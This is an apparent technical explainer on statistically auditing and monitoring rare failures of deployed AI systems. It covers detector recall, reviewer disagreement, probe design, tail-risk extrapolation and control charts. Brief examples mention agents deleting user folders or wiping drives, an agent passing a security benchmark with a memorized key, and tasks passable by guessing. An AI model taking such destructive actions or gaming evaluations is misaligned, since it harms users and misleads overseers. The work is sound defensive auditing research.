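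| Reviewer's recall | Clean records needed to rule out a rate of 5% | To rule out 2.5% | To rule out 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 119 | About 30,000 |
| 80% | 74 | 149 | About 37,400 |
| 50% | 119 | 239 | About 59,900 |

The figures for 5% match the paper's recommendation of about 75 transcripts for human graders and 120 for scanners. For 2.5%, the paper gives 99 transcripts at 100% recall and 199 at 50%, but by the same formula those sample sizes rule out only rates of 3% or more.

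Missed failures also increase the sample size needed to estimate a failure rate. Mohl and colleagues wanted a margin of error of five percentage points for flaw rates below 10%, and half the rate for higher ones. This required 147 transcripts at 95% recall, 177 at 80% and 292 at 50%.

Without the human check, no sample is large enough to rule out a rate below the scanner's false positive rate. The GPT-5.4 scanner for broken tools wrongly flagged 11% of sound transcripts, so it would flag about 11% of transcripts from a perfect benchmark. Scanners often misjudged what a benchmark was meant to test. For example, they flagged missing software packages as a fault in a benchmark where installing them was part of the task.

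The formula also needs the recall, r, which varied widely between types of flaw. The GPT-5.4 scanners caught 93% of the tasks that an agent could pass by guessing, but only 25% of those with unclear instructions about the answer format. An audit that covers nudity, medical advice and deleted files would need a separate estimate of recall for each, and the lowest could be far below the average.

### When reviewers disagree

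All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct, but people may disagree about what counts as a failure. Mohl and colleagues had graders score each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affected the result), with 1 for ambiguous evidence. In the transcripts they used to develop the scanner for leaked answers, 11% scored 2 or more, and 21% scored 1 or more. Counting ambiguous cases therefore nearly doubled the flaw rate, a larger effect than most of the statistical corrections have.

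In one ambiguous case from a cybersecurity benchmark, the agent broke into a web application with a secret key that it had apparently memorized from its training data. Two scanners and a human grader all gave the transcript a 1, because it was unclear whether this was a leaked answer or fair use of public knowledge. Adding reviewers would not resolve such a case. The auditor has to either settle the question in the audit's written definition or report two failure rates, one with the ambiguous cases and one without.

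Reviewers of multimodal records may also disagree because they guess differently about something the log doesn't show, such as whether a deleted folder had a backup. They may also interpret tone differently, so that one hears mockery in a voice that another finds flat.

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy, but reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict. Mohl and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Two runs of the GPT-5.4 scanner for leaked answers had a kappa of 0.74. But on a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 systematically mistook ordinary conversation for leaks. When a customer told the agent which order contained a tablet, GPT-5.4 gave the transcript a 3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader both gave it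 a 0. Running the scanner again would probably repeat the mistake.

A scanner can also agree closely with people and still have low recall. The GPT-5.4 scanner for unclear answer formats had a kappa of 0.74 with the human graders, second only to the scanner for guessable tasks among single scanners, but its recall was only 25%. It flagged 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts in the reviewed sample, but that sample deliberately overrepresented flagged transcripts. After weighting to correct for this, most of the flaws were in transcripts the scanner had passed. The graders could also read the scanners' explanations before giving their own scores, which may have raised the agreement.

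Labels on public benchmarks have similar problems. Most of MSSBench's labels can be predicted from image size, so a judge that agrees with them may be relying on image size. Its score on MSSBench is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts in an audit will be right.

The verdict also depends on the threshold applied to the judge's score, as the two rail scenes showed. Since exactly half of MSSBench's scenes are dangerous, an auditor could set the threshold at the median score without using labels. An auditor can't do this with a deployment log, because the share of failures is what they want to find out.

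### Confirmed failures among unknown records

Sometimes an operator has a list of confirmed failures, from complaints and past incidents, but no verdicts on any other records. Positive-unlabelled learning can train a detector on such data by treating the other records as a mixture of harmless records and undiscovered failures. Labelling them all harmless would train the detector to classify undiscovered failures as harmless.

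The usual assumption is that every failure had the same chance, c, of getting onto the list. For a record with features x,

chance that the record is on the list = c × chance that it is a failure.

A classifier trained to separate listed records from unlisted ones therefore ranks records in the right order, even though many of its training labels are wrong. Dividing its scores by c turns them into failure probabilities, and dividing the length of the list by c gives the total number of failures.

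To estimate c, the auditor can average the classifier's scores on listed failures that were not in its training data. This requires a second assumption, that records resembling the listed failures are always failures. Suppose the list has 400 failures and c is 0.5, so the true total is 800. If the assumption holds, the average score is 0.5 and the estimated total is 400/0.5 = 800. But if only one in ten records that look like the listed failures is a failure, as might happen with misread medicine labels, the average score is 0.05 and the estimated total is 8,000.

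The first assumption fails in most audits. If the 400 listed failures come from reviewing a random half of the flagged records in the example log, each flagged failure had a 50% chance of being listed and unflagged failures had no chance. Because of this same verification bias, even a perfect classifier would lead to an estimate of 800 failures, omitting the 200 that the detector missed. Complaints are no better as a source, because users notice some kinds of failure far more readily than others.

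If the list of failures is representative, the auditor can drop the second assumption and still get an upper bound on the failure rate, p. Suppose that 20% of the listed failures, but only 0.01% of all records, involve deleting a folder outside the user's project. Then p × 20% cannot exceed 0.01%, so p is at most 0.05%. This bound needs no confirmed harmless records, but it can be wrong if the list is not representative.

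The same method can reduce false alarms from a guard on a computer-use agent. The list then contains flagged actions that users confirmed were harmless, and the other flagged actions are unlabelled. The method assumes that users were equally likely to confirm every harmless action that was flagged. They probably confirm familiar actions, such as saving a file, more readily than unusual but equally harmless ones, in which case the classifier would keep flagging the unusual ones.

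### Labels that nobody may lawfully make

For some failures, obtaining the evidence would be illegal. In many countries, producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime, even for someone testing a model. An auditor cannot ask an image generator for such pictures to see whether it refuses, or pass suspicious outputs to ordinary reviewers. Databases of known abuse images do not solve the problem, because they do not contain newly generated pictures.

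A detector can still score the records, but the scores are hard to interpret. False positives can only raise the share of records that a detector flags, so the true failure rate is at most J/r, where J is the share flagged and r is the detector's recall. The judge at the start of this section flagged 10,899 records, so if its recall were 0.9, there would be at most 10,899/0.9, or about 12,110, failures. The bound requires a lower limit on recall, which auditors normally get by testing the detector on confirmed failures, but here they have no confirmed failures that they may use.

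Researchers at MIT and Thorn, a US non-profit that works against the sexual abuse of children, have a method that avoids generating child abuse imagery. It inspects a model's internal representations for signs that the model specialises in such imagery. The method classifies whole models rather than single records, so an accuracy of 100% means that it classified every model in a test set correctly. If the test set contained 30 specialised models, the rule of three would still allow the method to miss up to 10% of such models. Even a method that never missed one would not show how often a general-purpose generator produces such images.

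## What can be said about failures that never appear in the logs?

A kind of failure can be missing from a log because the situation that triggers it never arose, or because it arose and the system happened to behave well. Suppose a computer-use agent's log contains no case of the agent wiping a shared network drive. Perhaps nobody has asked it to tidy one yet. Or perhaps 50 people have asked, and the agent behaved well each time even though it wipes the drive once in 1,000 attempts on average. Generative systems usually choose their outputs partly at random, and at that failure rate, there is a 95% chance that all 50 attempts go well.

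An auditor can rerun a logged request as often as the budget allows, but if a request isn't in the log, somebody has to create the situation.

### Situations with no records

Weighting reviewed records corrects for uneven review, but a weight multiplies a record, and a missing situation has no record to multiply. The same problem arises when an auditor uses an old version's log to predict how a new version will behave. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each record the weight

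weight = share of the new version's steps with this situation and action / share of the old version's.

If the new version's share is 2% and the old version's was 0.1%, each record counts 20 times. If the old version's share was zero, the weight is undefined. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) points out that collecting more records from the old version does not help if that version never visits the situation.

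Thin coverage is more common than no coverage. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes measuring it by "blind mass", the share of all steps in a log whose combination of situation and action has fewer than τ records. The paper calculates blind mass for a multinational company's purchasing log, which covers 251,734 purchases and 1.6 million steps by people and ordinary software.

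The blind mass, which is the share of steps whose pairing of situation and action has too few records, depends on how finely the auditor describes a situation. Using only the latest activity, such as recording an invoice, gave 42 situations, and pairs with fewer than 1,000 records made up 3.2% of steps. Adding the item type, the invoice-checking rule, the value and whether a person or a program was acting gave 668 situations and raised the blind mass to 12.5%. Counting records by situation alone, without the action, would have given 4.6%. With a threshold of 50 records, the blind mass of the detailed version was 1.65%. Purchases averaged about six steps, so up to a tenth of them could include a step from a pair with fewer than 50 records.

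Good behaviour in well-covered situations limits the overall failure rate only as far as the blind mass allows. With B as the blind mass,

failure rate = (1 − B) × rate in well-covered pairs + B × rate in thinly covered pairs.

If B is 1.65%, and well-covered steps fail once in 10,000 times while thinly covered steps fail once in 100, the overall failure rate is 2.6 in 10,000, and nearly two thirds of failures come from the thinly covered steps. Even if 1,000 records are all harmless, the rule of three only bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example log.

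The blind mass leaves out pairs with no records, because their share of the log is zero. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, partly fills this gap. The share of future records that will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past records that are the only one of their kind. If 500 of the ten million records in the example log are one-offs, about 1 in 20,000 new records will be of a new kind. Even if all of these were failures, they would raise the failure rate by only half. This holds only if future use resembles past use, which may not be the case after a change such as a launch in a new country.

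### Designing probes

To learn about a missing situation, the auditor has to run the system in it. Li and colleagues call such a test run a probe, and their method, CAD, chooses probes that complement an existing log. Let d be the share of steps that the audited system would spend on each situation and action, and q the corresponding share in the log and probes combined. CAD chooses probes that minimise

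mismatch = sum of d² / q over all situations and actions.

The mismatch is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows without limit as q approaches zero for something the audited system does. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the final estimate is at most a constant times the mismatch divided by the number of runs.

Suppose a new agent will spend 80% of its steps on local files and 20% on network drives, while the log contains 100 runs that spent 99% of their steps on local files and 1% on network drives. The mismatch is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01 ≈ 4.6. Adding 25 probes in which the new agent works as usual lowers it to 1.5. Using all 25 probes on network drives instead lowers it to almost exactly 1, because the log already has plenty of steps on local files.

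A probe cannot start in every situation. To test what an agent does at a confirmation box that appears after five clicks, the auditor has to get it through those clicks first. CAD therefore requires the planned visits to each situation to equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from other situations, with later arrivals counting slightly less. It uses the log to estimate how the agent moves between situations, runs a third of the probes, updates its estimates and plans the next third.

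The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimated average score in three tests. The true scores were about 3 for the grid puzzle and 14 for the lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft.

| Test | Logged runs and probes | Log only | Random probes | Audited system running as usual | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzle | 100 and 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Lunar lander | 1,000 and 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
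| Driving | 1,000 and 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the grid puzzle, the estimate from the log alone typically had an error almost as large as the true value. CAD's advantage shrank as the number of probes grew, and with 200 probes, running the audited system as usual did almost as well.

The driving test used a simulator with real traffic recorded by Waymo. The log came from human drivers. The audited system was a trained driving program, which was penalised for leaving the road or overlapping another object. The method described each scene with 12 numbers about the car and its surroundings rather than camera images. With 500 logged runs and 100 probes, running the program as usual gave a slightly lower error than CAD, though the difference was within the margin of error.

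All these figures are average scores, and Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work. If fifty probes in a new situation all produce harmless responses, the failure rate there could still be about 6%. Probes can therefore reveal that a system often fails in a new situation, but finding a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses takes far more than fifty.

### Running the same input again

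*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* defines an input's elicitation probability as the chance that a single output shows the unwanted behaviour. A log usually has one output per input, so an input with an elicitation probability of 1% looks harmless 99 times out of 100. Sending the same input 100 times would produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep sampling on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a text safety benchmark.

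| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe outputs, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe output, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe output, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Five outputs per prompt were enough to measure the average failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and most of the prompts that could make Gemma fail. An auditor who wants only the failure rate should therefore spread the outputs over many inputs. Finding out which inputs are dangerous requires generating many outputs for some of them.

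Deep sampling took more than 850,000 outputs per model, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which prompts to sample. They trained a classifier on the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five outputs, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, the top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed later, 2.54 times as many as expected from a random choice. For Gemma, the figure was 1.87 times. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed did nearly as well, at 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. An auditor could easily apply this method to a log by rerunning the inputs that most resemble known failures.

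Some of these hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes. The automatic judge's labels matched a human's on 80% of 200 responses. If a judge wrongly flags one safe output in 1,000, independently, 14% of perfectly safe prompts will have at least one apparent failure among 150 outputs. For comparison, 16.0% of Qwen's apparently safe prompts and 3.8% of Gemma's failed under deep sampling. A person should confirm a prompt's first failure before the auditor calls the prompt dangerous.

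### Forecasting from the most dangerous inputs

Rerunning logged inputs reveals nothing directly about the inputs that future users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates to them from the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c),

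and fits C and c to the ten most dangerous queries in the sample. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow one of three patterns.

Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 queries, of which the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the most dangerous 0.1%. The values of −ln Q are 9.2 and 6.9, so looking at ten times as many queries lowers −ln Q by a quarter. Continuing the pattern, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of about 2%, and the most dangerous of a million about 5%. The auditor can then combine the probabilities of all n queries to get the chance of at least one failure:

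1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The main tests used text requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the rescaled probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

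Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Auditors usually care about the probability of any harmful output, which takes repeated sampling to estimate. A smaller test of this kind used 10,000 queries and sampled at least 100 outputs for each. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would produce a harmful output more than half the time.

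The forecast depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can distort it. It also assumes that the sample and future use come from the same distribution. The paper suggests using past queries as the sample, which suits an auditor who has a log. But the assumption fails if users change their requests in response to the system.

### Sampling from a less safe model

An auditor can estimate a rare failure rate from far fewer outputs by sampling from a less safe version of the model that fails often. Importance sampling then multiplies each failure by its probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the less safe one. If the less safe model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the deployed model gives it once in a million times, each occurrence counts as 0.00001 of a failure.

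*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the less safe model by steering, which means changing a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. It automatically searches for the settings that give the least noisy estimate. It also finds that small changes to an input can alter the probability of harm, so a low estimate for one logged request does not mean a reworded version is also low-risk.

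Logit-path extrapolation blends the token probabilities of the deployed model and a less safe model in varying proportions, measures the failure rate for blends that fail often, and extends the trend to the deployed model. For example, if a blend with 40% of the deployed model fails 10% of the time and one with 60% fails 1% of the time, each further 20% divides the rate by ten, so the deployed model should fail once in 10,000 times. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as the deployed model's share increases, a pattern that has been observed but not proven.

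The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open text model, using a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times and tried to predict which ones it would obey at least once in 100,000 attempts. They reported that extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk with fewer outputs, but does not show that each estimated rate was accurate.

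### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need no specially made unsafe model. Many developers reduce a failure by fine-tuning, so they already have a version from before the training and one from after it. ALE works in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to each token's probability, and can go beyond the original model:
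   ln p_α = ln p_before + α × (ln p_before − ln p_after) + a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
   At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model and at α = 0 the original. Higher values should make the failure common.
2. **Locate.** It draws a few outputs at each of several values of α and measures how far their probabilities have moved from the original model's. This needs no labels. It then picks a value, α*, just before the failure rate seems to level off, because the straight-line trend ends there.
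3. **Estimate.** It draws about 1,000 outputs at α*, has them labelled, and calculates the failure rate P* and the slope s of its logarithm. The rate at any other value β is then
   P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s).

The outputs used to estimate the failure rate also give the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its relative growth is the average relative growth of those probabilities. The two models' token probabilities show how fast each sampled failure becomes more likely as α rises.

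In the paper's main example, a model completes code that compares two secret passwords. A plain equality test can leak information through its timing, so the safe version takes the same time whatever the passwords are. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) were failures. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the fine-tuned model would fail about 3 times in 100,000. If the true slope were 10% higher, the rate would be less than half that, because the extrapolation covers such a long distance.

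Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, which can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. They also applied importance sampling to the same labelled outputs. The table shows five of the harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions and the failures were security flaws. In the table, an estimate of 1 equals the direct count.

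| Flaw and model version | Direct count per 100,000 | Share of failures that amplification reproduced | ALE estimate | Importance sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption, later version | 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Unsafe data loading, step 8 | 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Unsafe data loading, step 9 | 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Predictable encryption, earlier version | 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
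| Resource exhaustion, later version | 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling can only reweight failures that appear in the sample. In the first row, the amplified model wrote different faulty programs from the fine-tuned model, so the estimate was too low by a factor of almost 80. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count, so it did not reveal the error. In the second row, a rare failure happened to appear once and dominated the estimate. When amplification reproduced nearly all the failures, importance sampling was more accurate than ALE.

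An auditor can't tell these cases apart in advance, because the share that amplification reproduced can be calculated only from the direct counts. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but in the third row both estimates were far too low. The direct counts in the table are also rough, because each is based on 5 to 29 failures.

All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. ALE also requires fine-tuning that changed how often the failure occurs. If no training addressed the misreading of medicine labels, reversing the training may not make that error more common.

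### Searching for failures

Another way to find failures that are missing from a log is to train a model to provoke them. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with three models. A questioner writes questions about a photograph, the audited model answers them, and a verifier checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The questioner is trained with reinforcement learning and receives a reward for each valid question that the audited model gets wrong. The reward is larger if the question differs in meaning and opening words from earlier ones, and there is a penalty for invalid questions.

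On 1,000 everyday photographs, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 32.2% of an untrained questioner's valid questions wrong, and 47.6% of a trained questioner's. Training the questioner also raised the number of visual skills its questions tested from 109 to 126. Some of these mistakes could matter for safety. The assistant in the medicine example misread a label, and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still got 43% of the questions about labels wrong when it was the target of the search. But the study counted ordinary visual mistakes, not harm, and human judgements of whether an answer was wrong matched the automatic ones only 75% of the time.

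These percentages are not failure rates in use, because they depend on the questioner. Without the two rewards for variety, the same audited model got 66.7% of questions wrong on the same photographs, as the questioner kept repeating a few kinds of question that worked. The rate in use is

sum over all inputs of (share of uses with that input) × (its elicitation probability).

A search changes the first factor. The auditor could calculate how likely the questioner was to write a question, but not how likely a user is to ask it, so the auditor cannot correct the result by weighting it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* adds that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it searched in the wrong place.

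Once a search has found a failure, the auditor knows which log entries to check. Suppose the search shows that an assistant misreads decimal points on curved bottles, and the example log contains 2,000 questions about such bottles. If reviewers check 200 of them at random and find six failures, the log probably contains about 60 such failures. If the log contains no such questions, the auditor knows that the failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

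### Images, video and actions

Nearly all the rates for rare outputs come from text models. Repeated sampling would work on any system that lets the auditor resend inputs, but it takes more computing for outputs other than text. Running 1,000 logged inputs 100 times each produces 100,000 outputs. On one machine, this takes about six days at five seconds per picture and 139 days at two minutes per video clip. Each output also needs a verdict, and 100,000 is ten times the review budget in the example.

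Importance sampling and ALE use the probability of each output under two versions of the model, which outside auditors often cannot see. Diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise, do not directly provide a probability for the finished picture. Some image generators build pictures token by token and can provide one, but long outputs make the importance weights very uneven. Suppose the log-probabilities under the two versions differ by an independent random amount for each token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Kish's effective sample size is then about exp(−0.01 × number of tokens) times the actual sample size. That is 82% of the sample for a 20-token line of code but 0.005% for a 1,000-token picture, so 10,000 pictures would give an effective sample size below one.

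ALE's extrapolation does not use these weights, but Reichherzer and colleagues warn that in longer outputs, changes unrelated to the failure can distort the choice of α*. If the approach did work for pictures, the judge's errors would matter much less. With a failure rate of 12%, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds less than 1% to the failure count, whereas in the example log it multiplies the count by about eleven.

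For a computer-use agent, the input includes the state of the whole computer, with its files, open windows and web pages, and a record of clicks is not enough to restore it. The auditor also cannot repeat the request on the user's own machine, because one of the hundred runs might permanently delete the tax records. The operator therefore has to save a copy of the computer's state when the request arrives. At ten minutes a session, running 100,000 sessions one after another on a single copy would take almost two years.

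## How is a deployed system watched as it changes?

An audit describes how a system behaved in the past. By the time the audit is finished, the developer may have updated the model and users may have started asking it for new things. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, that relies on repeatedly measuring the running system instead of on documents from months ago. An operator who measures rare failures this way has to tell a real change from chance, and then work out what changed.

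Suppose the example system produces ten million new records every week, again with 1,000 failures and the same detector. The operator reviews one in eight of the flagged records, about 2,500, and another 2,500 drawn at random from the unflagged ones. On average, the operator finds 100 failures a week among the flagged records and one every 20 weeks among the unflagged ones.

### Adding up small deviations

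Counts of rare, independent events have a standard deviation of about the square root of their average, so a weekly count of confirmed failures that averages about 100 has a standard deviation of about 10. The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single count is more than three standard deviations from the average, here above 130. If flagged failures rise by 30%, about half of the weekly counts will exceed that limit.

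A smaller rise takes much longer to show. If the average goes from 100 to 110, a count above 130 turns up only about once in 44 weeks, treating the counts as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries evidence over from one week to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the week's count minus the usual average, divided by the standard deviation. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up in S, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and h is often set to 5. In the run below, the true average rises from 100 to 110 after week 3.

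| Week | Confirmed failures | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 107 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 101 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 118 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 109 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 121 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 104 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 115 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 117 | 1.7 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No single week comes near 130. The CUSUM takes about ten weeks on average to detect this rise, and it raises a false alarm about once in 940 weeks, compared with once in 740 for the Shewhart limit.

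*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, describes another running sum for counts below the average. An auditor needs this sum too, because a lasting fall in the count can mean either that the system has become safer or that the detector no longer recognises the system's failures. The methods apply to counts as well as measurements, and the international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021), covers both.

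The operator must choose k before knowing how large the change will be. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon (2022) warns that a wrong setting can cause false alerts or long delays, and proposes a chart for medical procedures that doesn't require specifying the expected increase in advance.

### Where the chart has almost nothing to add up

Suppose a model update doubles the failures that the detector misses, from 200 a week to 400. The flagged reviews still confirm about 100 failures. Only the unflagged reviews can reveal the change, and they now find one failure every 10 weeks instead of every 20.

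To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, with a 5% false alarm rate, the operator would need enough reviews to expect about nine failures at the old rate, which would take three and a half years. If flagged failures rise by 30%, from 100 to 130 a week, a single week's count is three standard deviations above the old average.

When most weeks have a count of zero, statisticians often chart the time between events instead. The operator could raise an alarm whenever two unflagged failures occur within a week of each other. This would give a false alarm about every eight years, but it would still take two years on average to detect the doubling. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, criticise an existing time-between-events chart for two types of event because it doesn't accumulate information and so misses small to moderate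 changes. Their CUSUM chart accumulates information and updates whenever either type of event occurs. Accumulating information would help here too, but even after the doubling there would be only about five unflagged failures a year to use.

### Looking every week

An operator who runs a fresh test at the 5% level every week will get at least one false alarm in about 93% of years, since 1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93. Testing all the data collected so far each week lowers this to roughly a third of years, because successive results overlap. An operator who keeps testing for long enough will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing has changed.

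Anytime-valid tests allow continuous looking. They work like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the system is safe. Suppose the hypothesis is that at most 4% of flagged records are failures. The auditor starts with $1 and bets, before each verdict, that the rate is really 8%. A failure then multiplies the money by 8/4 = 2, and a harmless record multiplies it by 92/96 ≈ 0.958. If the rate is exactly 4%, the expected multiplier is

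0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1,

and if the rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. Nobody can expect to profit from betting against a true hypothesis, so the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check the balance after every review and stop whenever it reaches $20. Ten failures in the first 100 reviews would bring it to about $22, while four would leave 27 cents.

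The same bets show that the operator gets evidence about flagged failures much faster than about unflagged ones. If the operator bets that flagged failures have risen from 100 a week to 130, a single week with 130 of them turns $1 into about $61, which is more than the $20 needed. A correct bet that unflagged failures have doubled would take about three years to turn $1 into $20.

Long safe periods cause a different problem. Each ordinary week with 100 failures cuts the first of those bets to about 2% of its value, so after ten such weeks it would take ten bad weeks to recover the original dollar. Dividing the dollar among bets that start at different times remedies this by leaving some of it unspent when the system changes.

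### Two opposed hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use such bets for audits in which the auditor chooses each case based on earlier verdicts and decides along the way when to stop. Such an audit cannot estimate an average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures, but it can test two other claims.

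The model's hypothesis is that the system scores at least q in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of its inputs. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will have settled, by the m-th review, on subgroups that score below q. Rejecting the model's hypothesis means that a failing subgroup exists, while rejecting the auditor's means that the system has passed this particular audit.

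Each hypothesis has its own running bet, and the audit stops when either bet reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The chance of rejecting a true hypothesis is then at most α, for any number of reviews and any way of choosing them. Running both tests does not raise that limit, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true. The bet against the auditor's hypothesis starts only at review m. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test could reject this hypothesis with probability above α, even when it is false.

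A pass is little evidence of soundness if the auditor is weak. It shows that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing subgroup, and then only as m grows without limit. The main experiment simulated which of 448 graduate-level science questions a model answered correctly, and made the model worse at chemistry. The threshold q was 85%. Auditors who sampled evenly across subjects and levels, or who learned where to look from 30 earlier cases and then stopped learning, often passed a model that had a failing subgroup. Auditors who retrained a predictor after every verdict found the weakness more often, especially with bets that also adapted to the estimated failure rate and allowed for a late start. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 reviews. No method reported a failing subgroup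 when there was none.

The results were similar for a real language-model pipeline that extracts social needs, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories even though it had no access to the category scores. A test on bird photographs, again with simulated errors, showed the same pattern.

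All these failing subgroups covered at least 5% of inputs and failed often. In the example log, 5% is 500,000 records. Even if all 1,000 failures were in one such group, it would fail only 0.2% of the time. An auditor who already knew which group to check would need about 7,700 reviews to show that its failure rate exceeds 0.1%.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the CUSUM raises an alarm because reviewers now confirm 120 failures a week among the flagged cases, up from 100. The system may have become less safe, but changes in its users, the detector or the reviewers could cause the same increase.

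| What changed | How 100 becomes 120 | Check |
|---|---|---|
| System | It fails 20% more often on the same requests | Send a fixed set of saved inputs to the old and new versions |
| Users | They send 40% more of the requests that cause half of all failures | Sort a constant random sample of requests by kind |
| Detector | An update raises its recall from 80% to 96% | Run the old detector alongside the new one |
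| Reviewers | They call another 0.8% of harmless flagged records failures | Have them re-review a fixed set of old records |

The operator should check the reviewers first, since most of the other checks depend on their verdicts. The operator can mix a set of records with settled verdicts into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers don't know which ones they have seen before. With 600 harmless flagged records in the set, a 0.8% shift would change about five verdicts. The set should include borderline cases, because a reviewer's standard is most likely to slip on these. If a judge model gives the verdicts, the operator should repeat the check whenever the provider updates the model.

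To test the system itself, the operator needs saved inputs that trigger failures fairly often, or the reruns will all be harmless. If these inputs trigger failures 20% of the time on average, 2,000 outputs from the old version should contain about 400 failures. If the new version fails 20% more often, the same number of outputs should contain about 480, a difference of about three standard deviations. Reviewers should see the two versions' outputs shuffled together, so that any change in their standards affects both equally. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) provides an anytime-valid version of this comparison, which limits false alarms at any sample size and needs only the models' outputs. With enough outputs, it will detect a difference in the measured behaviour, but it cannot detect a new kind of failure that none of the saved inputs triggers.

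Auditors can detect a change in users from their requests alone, without judging which responses failed. If questions about medicine labels make up 2% of requests, a random sample of 2,500 contains about 50. A 40% increase would raise that to 70, a difference of nearly three standard deviations. The sampling method has to stay the same from week to week, since a sample that favours suspicious records would change whenever the detector did. If failures increase because users ask different questions, harm still increases, but retraining the model because it has "got worse" would be the wrong response.

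Running the old and new versions of the detector on the same week of records shows both gains and losses in recall. Rescoring old failures can show losses but hardly ever gains, because the old detector flagged most of the failures already known. If reviewers find 120 failures using the new version and 100 using the old one, the extra 20 come from the detector update.

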